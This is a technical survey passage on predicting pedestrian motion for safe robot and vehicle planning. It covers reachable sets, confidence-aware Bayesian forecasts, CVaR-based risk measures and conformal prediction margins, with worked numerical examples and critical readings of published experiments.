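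Koschi and colleagues tested their method on 389 pedestrians from the same street scene and found no failures. They allowed for larger measurement errors, and their software raises the limits for anyone who exceeds them, so a runner gets a larger set. Both differences probably helped.

These tests are less demanding than they seem because Liu and colleagues chose the acceleration limit using the same Zurich recordings. Koschi and colleagues also achieved full coverage for 11 pedestrians in another team's recordings from a moving car, but there they allowed for velocity errors of up to 1.5 m/s, which extend the set by as much as 1.5 m every second.

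A limit of 0.6 m/s² is also low for a worst case. At that rate, someone walking at 1.4 m/s needs 2.3 seconds and 1.6 m to stop, and most people can stop much faster. The set therefore covers ordinary walking but not every movement a person can make. Raising the limit to 3 m/s² would cover more sudden movements, but it would increase the set's radius to 1.5 m after one second and 6 m after two.

### Trimming the set

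Large sets can stop traffic. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives an example in which the set for a pedestrian on a zebra crossing blocks two approaching cars. To avoid this, it builds the set from recordings of people in the same mode of behaviour. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) estimates an obstacle's likely control actions from its observed motion, without training data.

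Koschi and colleagues use traffic rules to trim a pedestrian's set, leaving out most of the roadway until the person's movements show that they are breaking a rule. In one example, a pedestrian had just stepped onto the road at 1.4 m/s, and the set stopped short of the far side on the assumption that the person would stop. Half a second later, after another step, the set grew to include crossing the whole road. A car at 13.8 m/s, the speed in another of their examples, travels almost 7 m in that time. Trimming therefore brings back some of the risk that a worst-case set should remove.

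A planner can also compute only the part of the reachable set that matters. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) calculates how far a vehicle can move in one direction, such as towards the robot, when its exact dynamics are unknown. For a simulated model car, this took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.46 for the full set. The result fell up to 4.8% short of the full set's extent, so a planner would need a small extra margin to keep its guarantee. The planner must repeat the calculation for each direction, so the method saves time only for one or two directions.

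In *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021) replace the physical limits with the confidence bounds of a learned model. They designed the method for a robot arm that helps a person get dressed, a task in which a robot would freeze if it assumed the person could be anywhere. The forecast is an ellipsoid for each time step, and the person stays inside the ellipsoids for the whole run with a chosen probability. This guarantee assumes that the person's movements are a smooth, deterministic function of where the person and the robot are.

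### A model that can lose confidence

A worst-case set is the same size for someone who has walked straight for ten seconds as for someone who is wandering about. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) make the width of the forecast depend on how well the person's recent behaviour fits a model.

The model assumes that people are noisily rational: they usually choose the actions that serve their goal best, but sometimes choose others. Let y be the person's position, u their next step and h the place they are heading for. The probability of each step is

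$$P(u\mid y;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(y,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(y,u')}},\qquad Q(y,u)=-\|u\|-\|y+u-h\| .$$

Q is minus the length of a route that begins with the step u and then goes straight to h, so a step that makes the route longer is less likely. The parameter β (unrelated to the β in the scenario bound) sets how much less likely. When β is zero, every step has the same probability, and when β is very large, the person almost always takes the shortest route. Other researchers call β the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model, since someone who leaves the expected route may have a good reason that the model does not include.

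Suppose a person with a distant goal can take a 1 m step in any of eight directions, 45° apart. The table uses the lowest and highest values of β that Fisac and colleagues tested.

| Next step | High confidence (β = 10) | Low confidence (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal | 90% | 13% |
| 45° to either side | 10% | 26% |
| Sideways or backwards | 0.01% | 61% |

The robot does not know β, so it gives each possible value a weight b(β) and updates the weights with Bayes' rule after every observed step:

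$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)=\frac{P(u\mid y;\beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u\mid y;\beta')\,b(\beta')} .$$

Suppose the two values in the table start with equal weight, and the person takes a step 45° to the left. That step has a probability of 4.8% under high confidence and 12.9% under low confidence, so the weight on low confidence rises from 50% to 73%. A second such step raises it to 88%. The forecast averages the two columns with these weights, so the probability that the next step is sideways or backwards grows from 30% to 44% and then to 54%. One step directly sideways would put more than 99.9% of the weight on low confidence.

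In practice, Fisac and colleagues use about ten values of β. Between observations, they gradually make the weights more equal so that old behaviour counts for less. They forecast later time steps by applying the step probabilities repeatedly.

### The quadcopter tests

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew to a target in the same space. The planner rejected any point where the collision probability exceeded 1%. It also allowed for the largest distance the quadcopter could stray from its planned path. The researchers compared the adaptive forecasts with forecasts that used a fixed β of 0.05 or 10.

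When people walked straight to a goal that the quadcopter knew, it performed about equally well with adaptive confidence and with either of the two fixed settings. When people stepped around a coffee spill that was missing from its map, the quadcopter with adaptive confidence nearly always kept a safe distance and reached its target sooner than with either fixed setting. When people visited two known places and then an unknown one, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one finished several seconds sooner.

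The team also flew a small quadcopter around a person. The flight showed that the method runs on real hardware, but it provided little evidence of how often the robot would hit someone. In the simulations, the recorded people could not react to the robot, which matches the paper's assumption that people do not make way for it.

In the coffee-spill walks, the robot with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the adaptive one did, even though it made the widest forecasts. Probability dilution may be the reason, since it would let more paths pass the 1% test.

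### Does replanning correct an underestimated risk?

Fisac and colleagues estimate the risk of a whole plan as the largest risk at any single step, which is a lower bound on the plan's true risk. They accept that this is optimistic, but argue that the robot replans constantly and will change course as the estimated risk rises.

The estimate is close to the truth if forecast errors persist, and in that case replanning has little to correct. But suppose a person standing near the robot's path could set off towards it at any time, with a 1% chance each second that this leads to a collision. The estimate stays at 1% each time the robot replans and rises only once the person sets off, so every step until then passes the 1% test. Over 20 seconds, however, the risk adds up to about 18%.

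Replanning can still prevent the collision if the robot has time to get out of the way. The quadcopter in these tests flew at no more than 0.25 m/s, and people walked at about 1 m/s. Fisac and colleagues counted a collision when the quadcopter entered a square with 0.3 m sides centred on the person. A quadcopter directly in someone's path must therefore move 0.15 m sideways, which takes 0.6 seconds at top speed. It can do this in time if the person is at least 0.75 m away when the forecast changes. With the 0.6 m combined radius from the two-person scene, the person would have to be about 2.4 m away. The quadcopter also needs time to accelerate, so the actual distances would be larger.

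The argument therefore holds for a small robot with early warning, but not in general. A planner could check the argument by testing whether the robot can still escape from each point on its path, but the lower bound does not include this test.

Faster computers do not solve the problem on their own. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model that runs on a graphics processor and simulates 8,192 futures in parallel, each with its own goal and β. A ten-step forecast for one person takes 8 milliseconds, compared with 229 for compiled code on an ordinary processor. The robot shared a 9.6 by 5.4 m room with up to five people and replanned 10 or 30 times a second, depending on the planner. Near misses still occurred, which Lu, Bui and colleagues attribute to tracking errors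 and to people who did not behave as the model assumed.

Lu and colleagues also found the forecasts too cautious. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) had already extended the method of Fisac and colleagues to several people, but in this small room the combined forecasts covered most of the free space. Lu and colleagues then ruled out fast movement for anyone the camera saw standing still. This left the robot room to move, but the forecasts no longer accounted for a person who suddenly sets off at speed.

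### Treating likely actions as equally possible

Another weakness of this model is that, at low confidence, it predicts random steps, which tend to cancel out. The forecast is wide but gives very little probability to an ordinary walk in a straight line. In the eight-direction example, someone who walks 4 m straight towards an unknown goal takes four steps in the same direction. If all directions are equally likely, that path has a probability of (1/8)⁴, or about 0.02%.

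*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by combining the probabilities with reachable sets. At each step, the method discards actions whose probability is below a threshold and treats all the others as equally possible. It then computes every position a person could reach through the remaining actions, while updating the belief about the person's goal. The method does not multiply the probabilities of successive steps, so it does not treat four moderately likely steps in a row as improbable.

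In their simulation, the robot's model included two possible goals, but the person walked towards a third, midway between them. The robot collided with the person when it used ordinary Bayesian forecasts. With the new sets, it went around the person safely, and the sets were much smaller than the full reachable set. Tests with a wheeled robot and a human participant gave similar results. The method can still fail if the threshold is too high, because it then discards actions the person might take.

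The same framework gives the time a robot needs to recognise how someone is behaving. In one example, the robot began 90% confident that a person was moving at random, when the person was actually walking nearly straight. The robot took between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% confident in the correct model, depending on how clearly the person's steps distinguished the two models. It took longest when the person kept walking 15° off the expected line. A robot that starts out expecting random motion may therefore stay overcautious for most of an encounter.

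Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, use several specific models of motion instead of one model with adjustable confidence. The models describe an obstacle that stands still, moves slowly, keeps its speed, moves fast, yields or behaves aggressively. Each model gains weight when it predicts a new observation well. Han and Zhu soften these updates and keep every weight above a minimum, so that a few noisy measurements cannot eliminate a model. If an obstacle stops yielding, the forecast can shift towards aggressive motion, whereas the model of Fisac and colleagues would only become less certain. If none of the models is right, though, the weight still shifts towards whichever one predicts least badly.

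The planner samples futures from the weighted models and compares the possible commands. Han and Zhu score each command with a measure between its average risk and its worst sampled future, because an average can hide a rare disaster and a single odd sample would determine the worst-case score.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst outcomes. The designer chooses the share α of outcomes that counts as the worst. If α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the cost of the single worst outcome.

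Suppose a robot can go through a gap or take a detour, and the planner has sampled 20 equally likely futures. In 18 of them, going through the gap has a penalty of 1. The penalty is 10 in another future, where someone steps close, and 30 in the last, where there is a collision. The detour has a penalty of 4 in every future.

| | Average | CVaR, worst 10% | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the gap | 2.9 | 20 | 30 |
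| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Two futures make up the worst 10%, so the gap's CVaR is (10 + 30)/2 = 20. A planner that minimizes the average chooses the gap, but one that minimizes CVaR takes the detour.

For a random cost C, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,E\big[\max(0,\,C-t)\big]\Big\} .$$

The minimum occurs when t is at the boundary of the worst share. In the example, t = 1 gives an expected excess of (9 + 29)/20 = 1.9. Dividing by 0.1 and adding 1 gives 20, as before.

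A chance constraint limits only how often a violation happens, whereas CVaR also accounts for how bad it is. In the two-person scene, the robot can pass if each person is less than 0.65 m closer to its path than forecast. In the worst 5% of cases, a person is 0.62 m closer on average, so the robot can pass with a margin of that size. In the worst 1%, the average is 0.80 m, so it cannot pass. CVaR has no advantage if the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, because limiting CVaR is then equivalent to limiting the collision probability. For example, a collision probability of 1% gives a CVaR of 0.2 for the worst 5% of cases.

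CVaR is also the average cost under a pessimistic forecast. It equals the highest average cost possible if each outcome can become up to 1/α times as likely as predicted. In the example, 1/α is ten, so the two costly futures go from 5% each to 50% each, and the average becomes 20. This protects the planner against a predictor that underestimates dangerous outcomes by up to that factor. It does not protect against a motion to which the predictor assigns zero probability, because scaling leaves that probability at zero. A reachable set would include that motion if it were within the physical limits.

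### Tail risk in RCSP

Han and Zhu score each command by its average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of its risk. A safety filter then checks the highest-scoring command over a short distance and can replace it. They tested several versions in simulated bottlenecks, with 60 runs each.

| Version | Completion rate | Collision rate | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete planner | 100% | 0% | 0% |
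| Fixed weights on the motion models | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average risk instead of CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| No safety filter | 18.3% | 46.7% | 35.0% |

The filter made by far the largest difference. When CVaR was replaced with the average, one more run out of 60 failed, which could easily be chance. Updating the model weights didn't change the number of completed runs or collisions. The complete planner took 536 milliseconds to compute each command, and a person can walk more than half a metre in that time.

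On DynaBARN, a public benchmark with moving obstacles, updating the weights seemed to help more. The completion rate was 80% with updating and 63% without, although the difference was not statistically conclusive. Two established planners did better, at 97% and 93%. All the tests were simulations. Han and Zhu recommend their method as an addition to existing planners, not a replacement.

### A predictor trained to expect costly outcomes

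Estimating CVaR while the robot is moving takes many samples, because high-cost futures are rare. If CVaR is computed over the worst 5% of futures, there is a 44% chance that 16 random samples include none of them. *RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training the predictor to produce high-cost futures more often than they really occur. The planner then approximates CVaR with an ordinary average over a few samples.

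The method starts with a standard predictor in two parts. An encoder turns a person's past path into a probability distribution over a few hidden variables, and a decoder turns each sample of those variables into a future path. Both parts stay fixed after training on normal data. A second encoder then learns to shift the distribution, using the person's past path, the robot's planned path and the desired level of caution.

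Let p be the original forecast distribution, q the shifted one, and J(Y) the cost to the robot if the person follows path Y. The training aims for

$$E_{Y\sim q}\big[J(Y)\big]=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(J(Y)\big)\quad\text{with } Y\sim p \text{ on the right-hand side.}$$

Many distributions satisfy this equation, so training also penalizes differences between q and p. For the robot at the gap, q might make the two costly futures ten times as likely. Estimating the right-hand side takes many samples, but this happens during training, when there is time to draw them. Training also penalizes underestimates of the risk more heavily than large overestimates.

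Nishimura and colleagues first tried this in a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian who crosses the road either slowly or quickly. In one scene the two speeds were equally likely, and only the slow one led to a collision. With caution set to the worst 5%, the predictor forecast mostly slow crossings.

The usual approach pairs an unbiased predictor with a planner that estimates the conditional value at risk (CVaR). In 500 simulated encounters, this approach led to noticeably more dangerous plans when it had fewer than 16 samples, while the biased predictor worked about equally well with any number.

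In a test of distribution shift, pedestrians moved 25% slower than in the training data. The measure is a cost that rises as the time to a possible collision shortens.

| Predictor and planner | Samples | Pedestrians | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased predictor, ordinary average | 64 | As in training | 0.23 |
| Unbiased predictor, ordinary average | 64 | 25% slower | 0.44 |
| Unbiased predictor, CVaR in the planner | 64 | 25% slower | 0.37 |
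| Biased predictor, ordinary average | 64 | 25% slower | 0.34 |
| Unbiased predictor, CVaR in the planner | 1 | 25% slower | 0.46 |
| Biased predictor, ordinary average | 1 | 25% slower | 0.34 |

The biased predictor removed about half of the increase in cost, even with a single sample. With 64 samples it did only slightly better than the usual approach, so its main benefit is speed. The test also suited the method, because it used slow crossings, the danger that the predictor had learned to exaggerate. The cost doesn't measure how often collisions happen, so it is unclear how many accidents the method would prevent.

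Nishimura and colleagues also trained the predictor on real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, without connecting it to a planner. With caution set to the worst 5% of outcomes, the average cost of the biased predictor's samples was close to the CVaR they estimated from many samples of the unbiased one. The biased forecasts were much less accurate. The best of 16 sampled paths ended 10.1 m from the true position, compared with 3.8 m for the unbiased predictor. Other software that needs to know where a road user will probably go should therefore use the unbiased version.

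The predictor underestimated the risk at its most extreme setting, which targets the single worst outcome. Nishimura and colleagues warn that the method may be inadequate for very rare catastrophes, or where designers want extremely conservative behaviour.

The Waymo version also was not given the robot car's planned path, so it had to infer what the car would do. In one failure, it forecast motion that would have been dangerous only if the car had gone straight, but the car did not go straight. Such forecasts can block a safe plan and miss the real danger. The predictor also treats each road user separately and leaves out how they avoid one another. Nishimura and colleagues note that this makes the forecasts too pessimistic, since a driver who sees a collision coming will usually brake or steer away.

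## Safety margins calibrated on recorded prediction errors

A planner can also take its safety margin from the predictor's past errors. If the predictor missed by less than 0.8 m in 95% of recorded cases, and the people the robot meets behave like those in the recordings, a margin of 0.8 m should cover about 95% of new cases. Conformal prediction turns this idea into an exact guarantee, without assuming Gaussian errors or a limit on acceleration. Shen and colleagues present it as a remedy for the lack of calibrated uncertainty estimates in many neural predictors.

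### From recorded errors to a margin

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Divide the recorded trajectories into a training set and a calibration set, and train the predictor on the training set only.
2. Run the predictor on each of the K calibration trajectories and measure the distance between the forecast and the true position.
3. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest.
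4. Use the p-th smallest error as the margin, where

$$p=\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil .$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The prediction region is a disc around the forecast with the margin as its radius.

Suppose the calibration set has nine trajectories, with errors of 0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.90 m. For a risk level of 20%, p is 8 and the margin is 0.55 m. For 10%, p is 9 and the margin is 0.90 m. For 5%, p is 10, but there is no tenth error, so the margin is infinite. A finite margin requires K to be at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 19 trajectories for a risk level of 5% and 99 for 1%.

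The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution have this property. The next person's error is then equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 errors. In the example, it has a one in ten chance of being the smallest, a one in ten chance of being the second smallest, and so on, so it is at most 0.55 m with a probability of 80%. In general, if no two errors are equal,

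$$P(\text{new error}\le\text{margin})=\frac{p}{K+1}\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The guarantee depends only on the ranks of the errors, so the errors can have any distribution. It holds even for a poor predictor, but the margins are then large. Coverage at any single forecast step exceeds the target by less than 1/(K + 1), which is under 0.05 percentage points with 2,000 trajectories.

Exchangeability restricts which recordings a designer can use. Errors are usually smaller on the training set than on new people, so the calibration set must be separate. Successive errors from the same walk resemble one another, so they are not exchangeable with a new person's error. Designers therefore treat each whole trajectory as one case and compute a separate margin for each forecast step.

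### What the guarantee averages over

The stated probability is an average over the people the robot might meet and the calibration sets the designer might have recorded, so an unlucky calibration set can give coverage below the stated probability (*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, 2026). Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, consider about 1,000 calibration cases sufficient for most purposes. With a 90% target, that many cases typically give coverage between 88% and 92%.

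Planners often need much smaller risk levels, where luck in which errors were recorded for calibration matters more. If a designer splits a 5% risk evenly over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%. The ranges below follow from the distribution of coverage that Angelopoulos and Bates give for a fixed calibration set.

| Calibration trajectories | Margin | True probability of a miss at one step, in 90% of calibration sets |
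|---|---|---|
| 399 | Largest error | 0.01% to 0.75% |
| 2,000 | 5th largest error | 0.10% to 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 25th largest error | 0.17% to 0.34% |

With 399 trajectories, the fewest that give a finite margin, there is a 37% chance that the true probability of a prediction error exceeding the margin is above the 0.25% target.

A stricter version of the method limits the risk for the particular calibration set in use, with a chosen level of confidence. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes several formulas for this, all of which select a higher quantile of the errors. For example, to be 99% confident that the probability of a miss is at most 0.25%, a designer with 2,000 trajectories must use the largest error instead of the fifth largest.

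Coverage averaged over people can hide failures concentrated in a small group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the regions always contain the true value for the larger group and never for the smaller one, average coverage still meets a 90% target. In a crowd, the smaller group could be the people who turn suddenly. Calibrating separately for each group solves this if the robot can tell the groups apart in time, but each group then needs its own recordings. At a risk of 0.25% per step, calibration for people who turn suddenly requires at least 399 of their trajectories.

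### From a margin to a planning constraint

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland et al., 2023) builds these margins into MPC. For each calibration scene and forecast step, the method records the largest error among all the people present. A single margin then covers everyone at that step, so the method has to divide the risk only among steps, not among people.

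Let C be the margin for a given step. The planner keeps the robot's position p at least r + C from each forecast position ŷ. If the person's true position y is within C of the forecast, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|p-y\|\ \ge\ \|p-\hat y\|-\|y-\hat y\|\ \ge\ (r+C)-C\ =\ r ,$$

so there is no collision. To cover a trip of T steps, Lindemann and colleagues allow each step a risk of δ/T, which keeps the total within δ by Boole's inequality.

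Their first experiment has 2,000 calibration trajectories, 20 steps and a risk level of 5%. Each step gets a risk level of 0.25%, so p is 2,001 × 0.9975 rounded up, or 1,996. The margin at each step is therefore the 1,996th smallest error, which is the fifth largest. If the risk were not divided among the steps, the margin would be the 1,901st smallest error, and a finite margin would require only 19 trajectories instead of 399.

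### A guarantee for the whole trip

A robot that plans once and makes no new observations must rely on its initial forecasts for every later step, so the margins for distant steps are large and there may be no valid plan. A robot that replans at every step reaches each new position one step after planning it, so the safety of that position depends only on the latest one-step forecast.

The closed-loop theorem of Lindemann and colleagues uses this fact. Let ŷ(t+1|t) be the forecast made at time t for the next step, and C(t+1|t) its margin. With a risk of δ/T for each of these forecasts,

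$$P\big(\|y_{t+1}-\hat y_{t+1|t}\|\le C_{t+1|t}\ \text{ for all } t=0,\dots,T-1\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

If the planner also satisfies its clearance constraint every time it replans, the probability that the robot avoids collisions throughout the trip is at least 1 − δ. The theorem therefore bounds the risk of the whole trip, unlike the scenario planners described earlier, which limit the risk of each plan.

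The theorem assumes that the planner finds a valid plan at every step. This is a strong assumption, because a robot can keep its distance now but be in a position where every possible next step brings it too close to someone. If the planner fails at some point in 10% of trips, the same proof guarantees only a collision risk of at most δ + 10%. The proof doesn't use the margins for distant steps, but they help the robot avoid positions with no safe next step. Lindemann and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when the predicted situation changes little from one step to the next, since margins usually shrink as the forecast moment approaches. It is much less reasonable when a pedestrian suddenly turns, which was when the planner of de Groot and colleagues froze.

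Another assumption is that the robot's actions do not affect how people move. Lindemann and colleagues think this is approximately true of a car that drives cautiously, but acknowledge that a robot could change a pedestrian's behaviour by getting very close. The calibration trajectories must also be independent and come from the same distribution as the motion the robot will meet. Guo and colleagues note that standard split calibration is not designed to track errors that change over time, so some planners update their margins online. For small distribution shifts, Lindemann and colleagues suggest a robust version of conformal prediction that remains valid for every distribution within a chosen distance of the original.

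### Three pedestrians in simulation

The first experiment used scenes of three simulated pedestrians, observed eight times a second. Lindemann and colleagues generated 4,500 of these scenes, with 2,000 for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The predictor was a recurrent neural network that shares information between neighbouring pedestrians. Each trip lasted 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds.

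In 498 of the 500 test scenes (99.6%, compared with a target of 95%), every pedestrian stayed inside the regions calculated at the start for all 20 steps. The average trip penalty, which increases with the square of the robot's speed, was 414 when the robot followed its initial plan and 367.1 when it replanned. This 11% reduction occurred because new observations gave the robot smaller regions and a more direct path.

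This experiment provides evidence about coverage and cost, but not about collisions. In the runs shown, Lindemann and colleagues set the required distance between the robot and the pedestrians to zero. Distance can't be negative, so no run could violate the safety condition.

The coverage was high because the regions were larger than a 5% risk level required. The cause was dividing the risk among steps, which makes the regions larger than necessary when the same few unpredictable people cause most of the misses. The observed rate of 0.4% suggests that this happened, although it comes from only two scenes.

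### A car at a crowded intersection

In the second experiment, a car in the CARLA driving simulator crossed an intersection with four pedestrians, who had random starting points, destinations and speeds. Lindemann and colleagues recorded 2,600 pedestrian scenes and used 1,000 for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. During each 30-second run, the car replanned twice a second and looked five seconds ahead. It could not plan the whole trip in advance because the regions for distant steps left no valid path.

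The car violated the safety distance in one of the 100 runs, fewer than the five allowed at a 5% risk level. About one position in 6,700 fell outside the one-step prediction regions, compared with the one in 600 that the target allowed. Lindemann and colleagues say the results confirm the closed-loop theorem, but they had changed the method in three ways, so it no longer met the theorem's conditions.

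The margins were calculated for a trip of 30 steps, although the trip had 60, because there were too few calibration trajectories. With a risk of 5%/30 at each step, the guaranteed limit on the total risk over 60 steps is 10%, not 5%. The 1,500 trajectories would have given a finite margin for 60 steps, but that margin would have been the largest error in the calibration set instead of the second largest.

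The theorem requires a separate margin for each moment of the trip, even for forecasts that look equally far ahead. These margins turned out to be similar, so Lindemann and colleagues simplified by using the smallest one throughout. This made the margin somewhat smaller than the theorem requires at every other moment, so coverage could fall below the target.

Finally, Lindemann and colleagues added slack variables so that the planner always returns a plan. They needed these because the planner's simple model of the car did not match the simulated car exactly. When the planner cannot find a valid plan, it can break the clearance constraint with a penalty, and the robot may then be closer to a forecast position than the margin allows. The paper does not report how often this happened.

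The experiment therefore shows that a practical variant worked well at one simulated intersection, but one violation in 100 runs is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 4.7%, at 95% confidence. The test pedestrians in both experiments followed paths generated in advance, so the robot could not influence them and the assumption that it does not influence people was automatically satisfied.

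### Scoring a whole trajectory at once

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid dividing the risk among steps. They give each calibration trajectory a single score, the largest weighted error at any step:

$$R=\max(\alpha_1R_1,\ \alpha_2R_2,\ \dots,\ \alpha_TR_T),$$

where R₁ to R_T are the errors at each step and α₁ to α_T are the weights. If C is the conformal quantile of these scores, the region at step k has a radius of C/αₖ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the person stays inside all T regions.

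The weights are necessary because errors grow with time. Suppose typical errors are 0.1 m at the first step and 1 m at the last. With equal weights, the last step would determine almost every score, and the region would have a radius of about 1 m even at the first step. Giving the first step ten times the weight of the last shrinks the first step's radius to about 0.1 m.

Cleaveland and colleagues choose weights that add up to 1 and minimize the quantile of the scores. This computation takes about 0.2 seconds and is done before the robot starts. They fit the weights on trajectories separate from the calibration set, because weights fitted to the calibration errors would make those errors look smaller than the errors on new people.

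Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, with a coverage target of 95%. In each of 100 trials, they used 50 trajectories to choose the weights and 596 to calculate the regions. Average coverage was 95.6%. Dividing the risk among steps gave 99.5% coverage but much larger regions. The method reduced the size of the regions less for forecasts of a fighter jet's altitude. They attribute this difference to the longer tail of the pedestrian errors, which makes the extreme quantiles needed for each step especially large.

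Scoring whole trajectories also reduces the minimum calibration set from 399 trajectories to 19, plus the trajectories used to set the weights. A larger set is still better because small ones give unreliable coverage. Cleaveland and colleagues did not connect their regions to a planner. Their guarantee covers a single set of forecasts made at one moment, but the closed-loop theorem needs a guarantee that covers every one-step forecast made during a trip. A designer could apply the same method to those forecasts by scoring each calibration trip by its largest one-step error.

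### The two-person gap again

In the two-person scene, where the gap is 2.5 m wide, a very large calibration set would give the following conformal margins. The last two rows repeat earlier results for comparison.

| Rule for a 5% risk | Margin | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, risk split over 20 steps | 1.10 m | 3.4 m |
| Conformal, whole trajectory scored at once, if each person's error stays constant | 0.81 m | 2.8 m |
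| Gaussian, risk split over 40 pairs | 0.91 m | 3.0 m |
| Exact risk, if each person's error stays constant | 0.59 m | 2.4 m |

Scoring whole trajectories helps considerably, but the robot still cannot pass. The true risk of going through is only 3.0%. The remaining conservatism comes from using a disc, which protects against errors in every direction, including those that take the person away from the robot. The largest margin that fits in the gap is 0.65 m, and both people would be inside discs of that size only 82% of the time. Most of the other 18% of cases are harmless, because the person is farther from the robot's path than forecast or has moved along it without getting close enough to touch the robot.

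Coverage of 95% guarantees a collision risk of at most 5%, but the actual risk can be much lower. The Gaussian margin is smaller than the conformal margin with split risk because it covers only errors towards the robot. However, it is valid only if the errors are Gaussian.

### Larger regions for harder forecasts

Designers can also make the margin depend on the situation. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call the choice of error score the most important decision in conformal prediction. One of their example scores divides each error by σ, the predictor's estimate of the error's spread. If q is the conformal quantile of these ratios, the margin for a new person is qσ.

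The margin qσ resembles the Gaussian margin zσ, but the multiplier q comes from recorded errors instead of a table of the normal distribution. If q is 3, a person whose forecast has a spread of 0.2 m gets a margin of 0.6 m, and one with a spread of 0.5 m gets 1.5 m. The robot can therefore pass close to predictable people and keep away from unpredictable ones. The average guarantee holds even if the estimates of σ are poor, but the margins are then too large for some people and too small for others.

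### Less confidence for distant steps

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, calculate how confident the robot can be that a given location is safe at a given time. The usual method starts with a chosen confidence level and calculates a margin from it. Their confidence is the share of calibration trajectories whose largest error at that time was no greater than the distance from the location to the nearest forecast position. If that distance is 0.8 m and 930 of 1,000 errors were no greater, the confidence is 93%.

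One of their planners searches a map for a route that balances travel time against confidence. It groups the times at which each location is safe into intervals, so it does not have to examine every time step separately. Another planner grows a tree of random movements and requires less confidence for steps further in the future:

$$c(t)=c_{\text{end}}+(c_{\text{start}}-c_{\text{end}})\Big(1-\frac tH\Big).$$

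The required confidence falls steadily from c_start at the current time to c_end at the horizon H. Requiring high confidence in distant, uncertain forecasts could leave the robot without a valid plan, and replanning gives it a chance to correct later movements. This planner also updates its margins online.

The guarantee for a whole plan is weak because Liang and colleagues add up the failure probabilities of all the steps, as in Boole's inequality. If the required confidence falls from 99% now to 90% ten steps ahead, the failure probabilities over those ten steps add up to about 60%. The route planner also chooses its confidence levels after seeing the forecasts, whereas a conformal guarantee applies to a level chosen in advance. If the planner accepts low confidence mainly in crowded places, and forecasts are also worse there, the true risk can be higher than the calculated risk.

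The evidence is a few illustrative simulations. In one, the tree planner guided a robot past three moving obstacles, while a version that checked confidence only after choosing its movements collided. Liang and colleagues report no collision or completion rates, so it is unclear how much the falling schedule improves on a fixed confidence level.

### Errors in the robot's own motion

The robot's own position can also differ from the plan, as it did in the CARLA experiment. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) uses conformal prediction to account for this. It assumes that the obstacles are known and stationary, but that the robot does not move exactly as its model predicts.

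Each calibration case is a planning problem with its own obstacles, starting point and goal. Natraj and colleagues plan several command sequences with the approximate model, execute them on the real system and record the largest distance between the planned and actual states at any time. The margin is the conformal quantile of these distances. The planner then enlarges every obstacle by the margin and shrinks the goal region by the same amount, so the robot still reaches the goal if it drifts. Any existing planner can solve the adjusted problem.

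In theory, the score for each problem is the worst deviation over every command sequence that the model predicts would work. Natraj and colleagues cannot test them all, so they try ten. This can underestimate the worst deviation, so the guarantee is only approximate in practice. The guarantee is also an average over planning problems, so the risk on a particular map may be higher.

The simulated tests of the method used a car that moved 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicted, and a quadrotor with a learned model and random disturbances. Each system had 100 calibration problems and 100 test problems. With a required success probability of 90%, the quadrotor completed all the plans it received. Without the margin, it completed about 55% of the same planner's plans on the same problems.

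These figures exclude problems for which the planner found no plan, so they are not completion rates in the usual sense. The planner found fewer plans as the required probability rose, because the margin grew and left less free space. For the car, it also found fewer plans when the model was less accurate. The highest required probability tested was 90%, which still allows one failure in ten.

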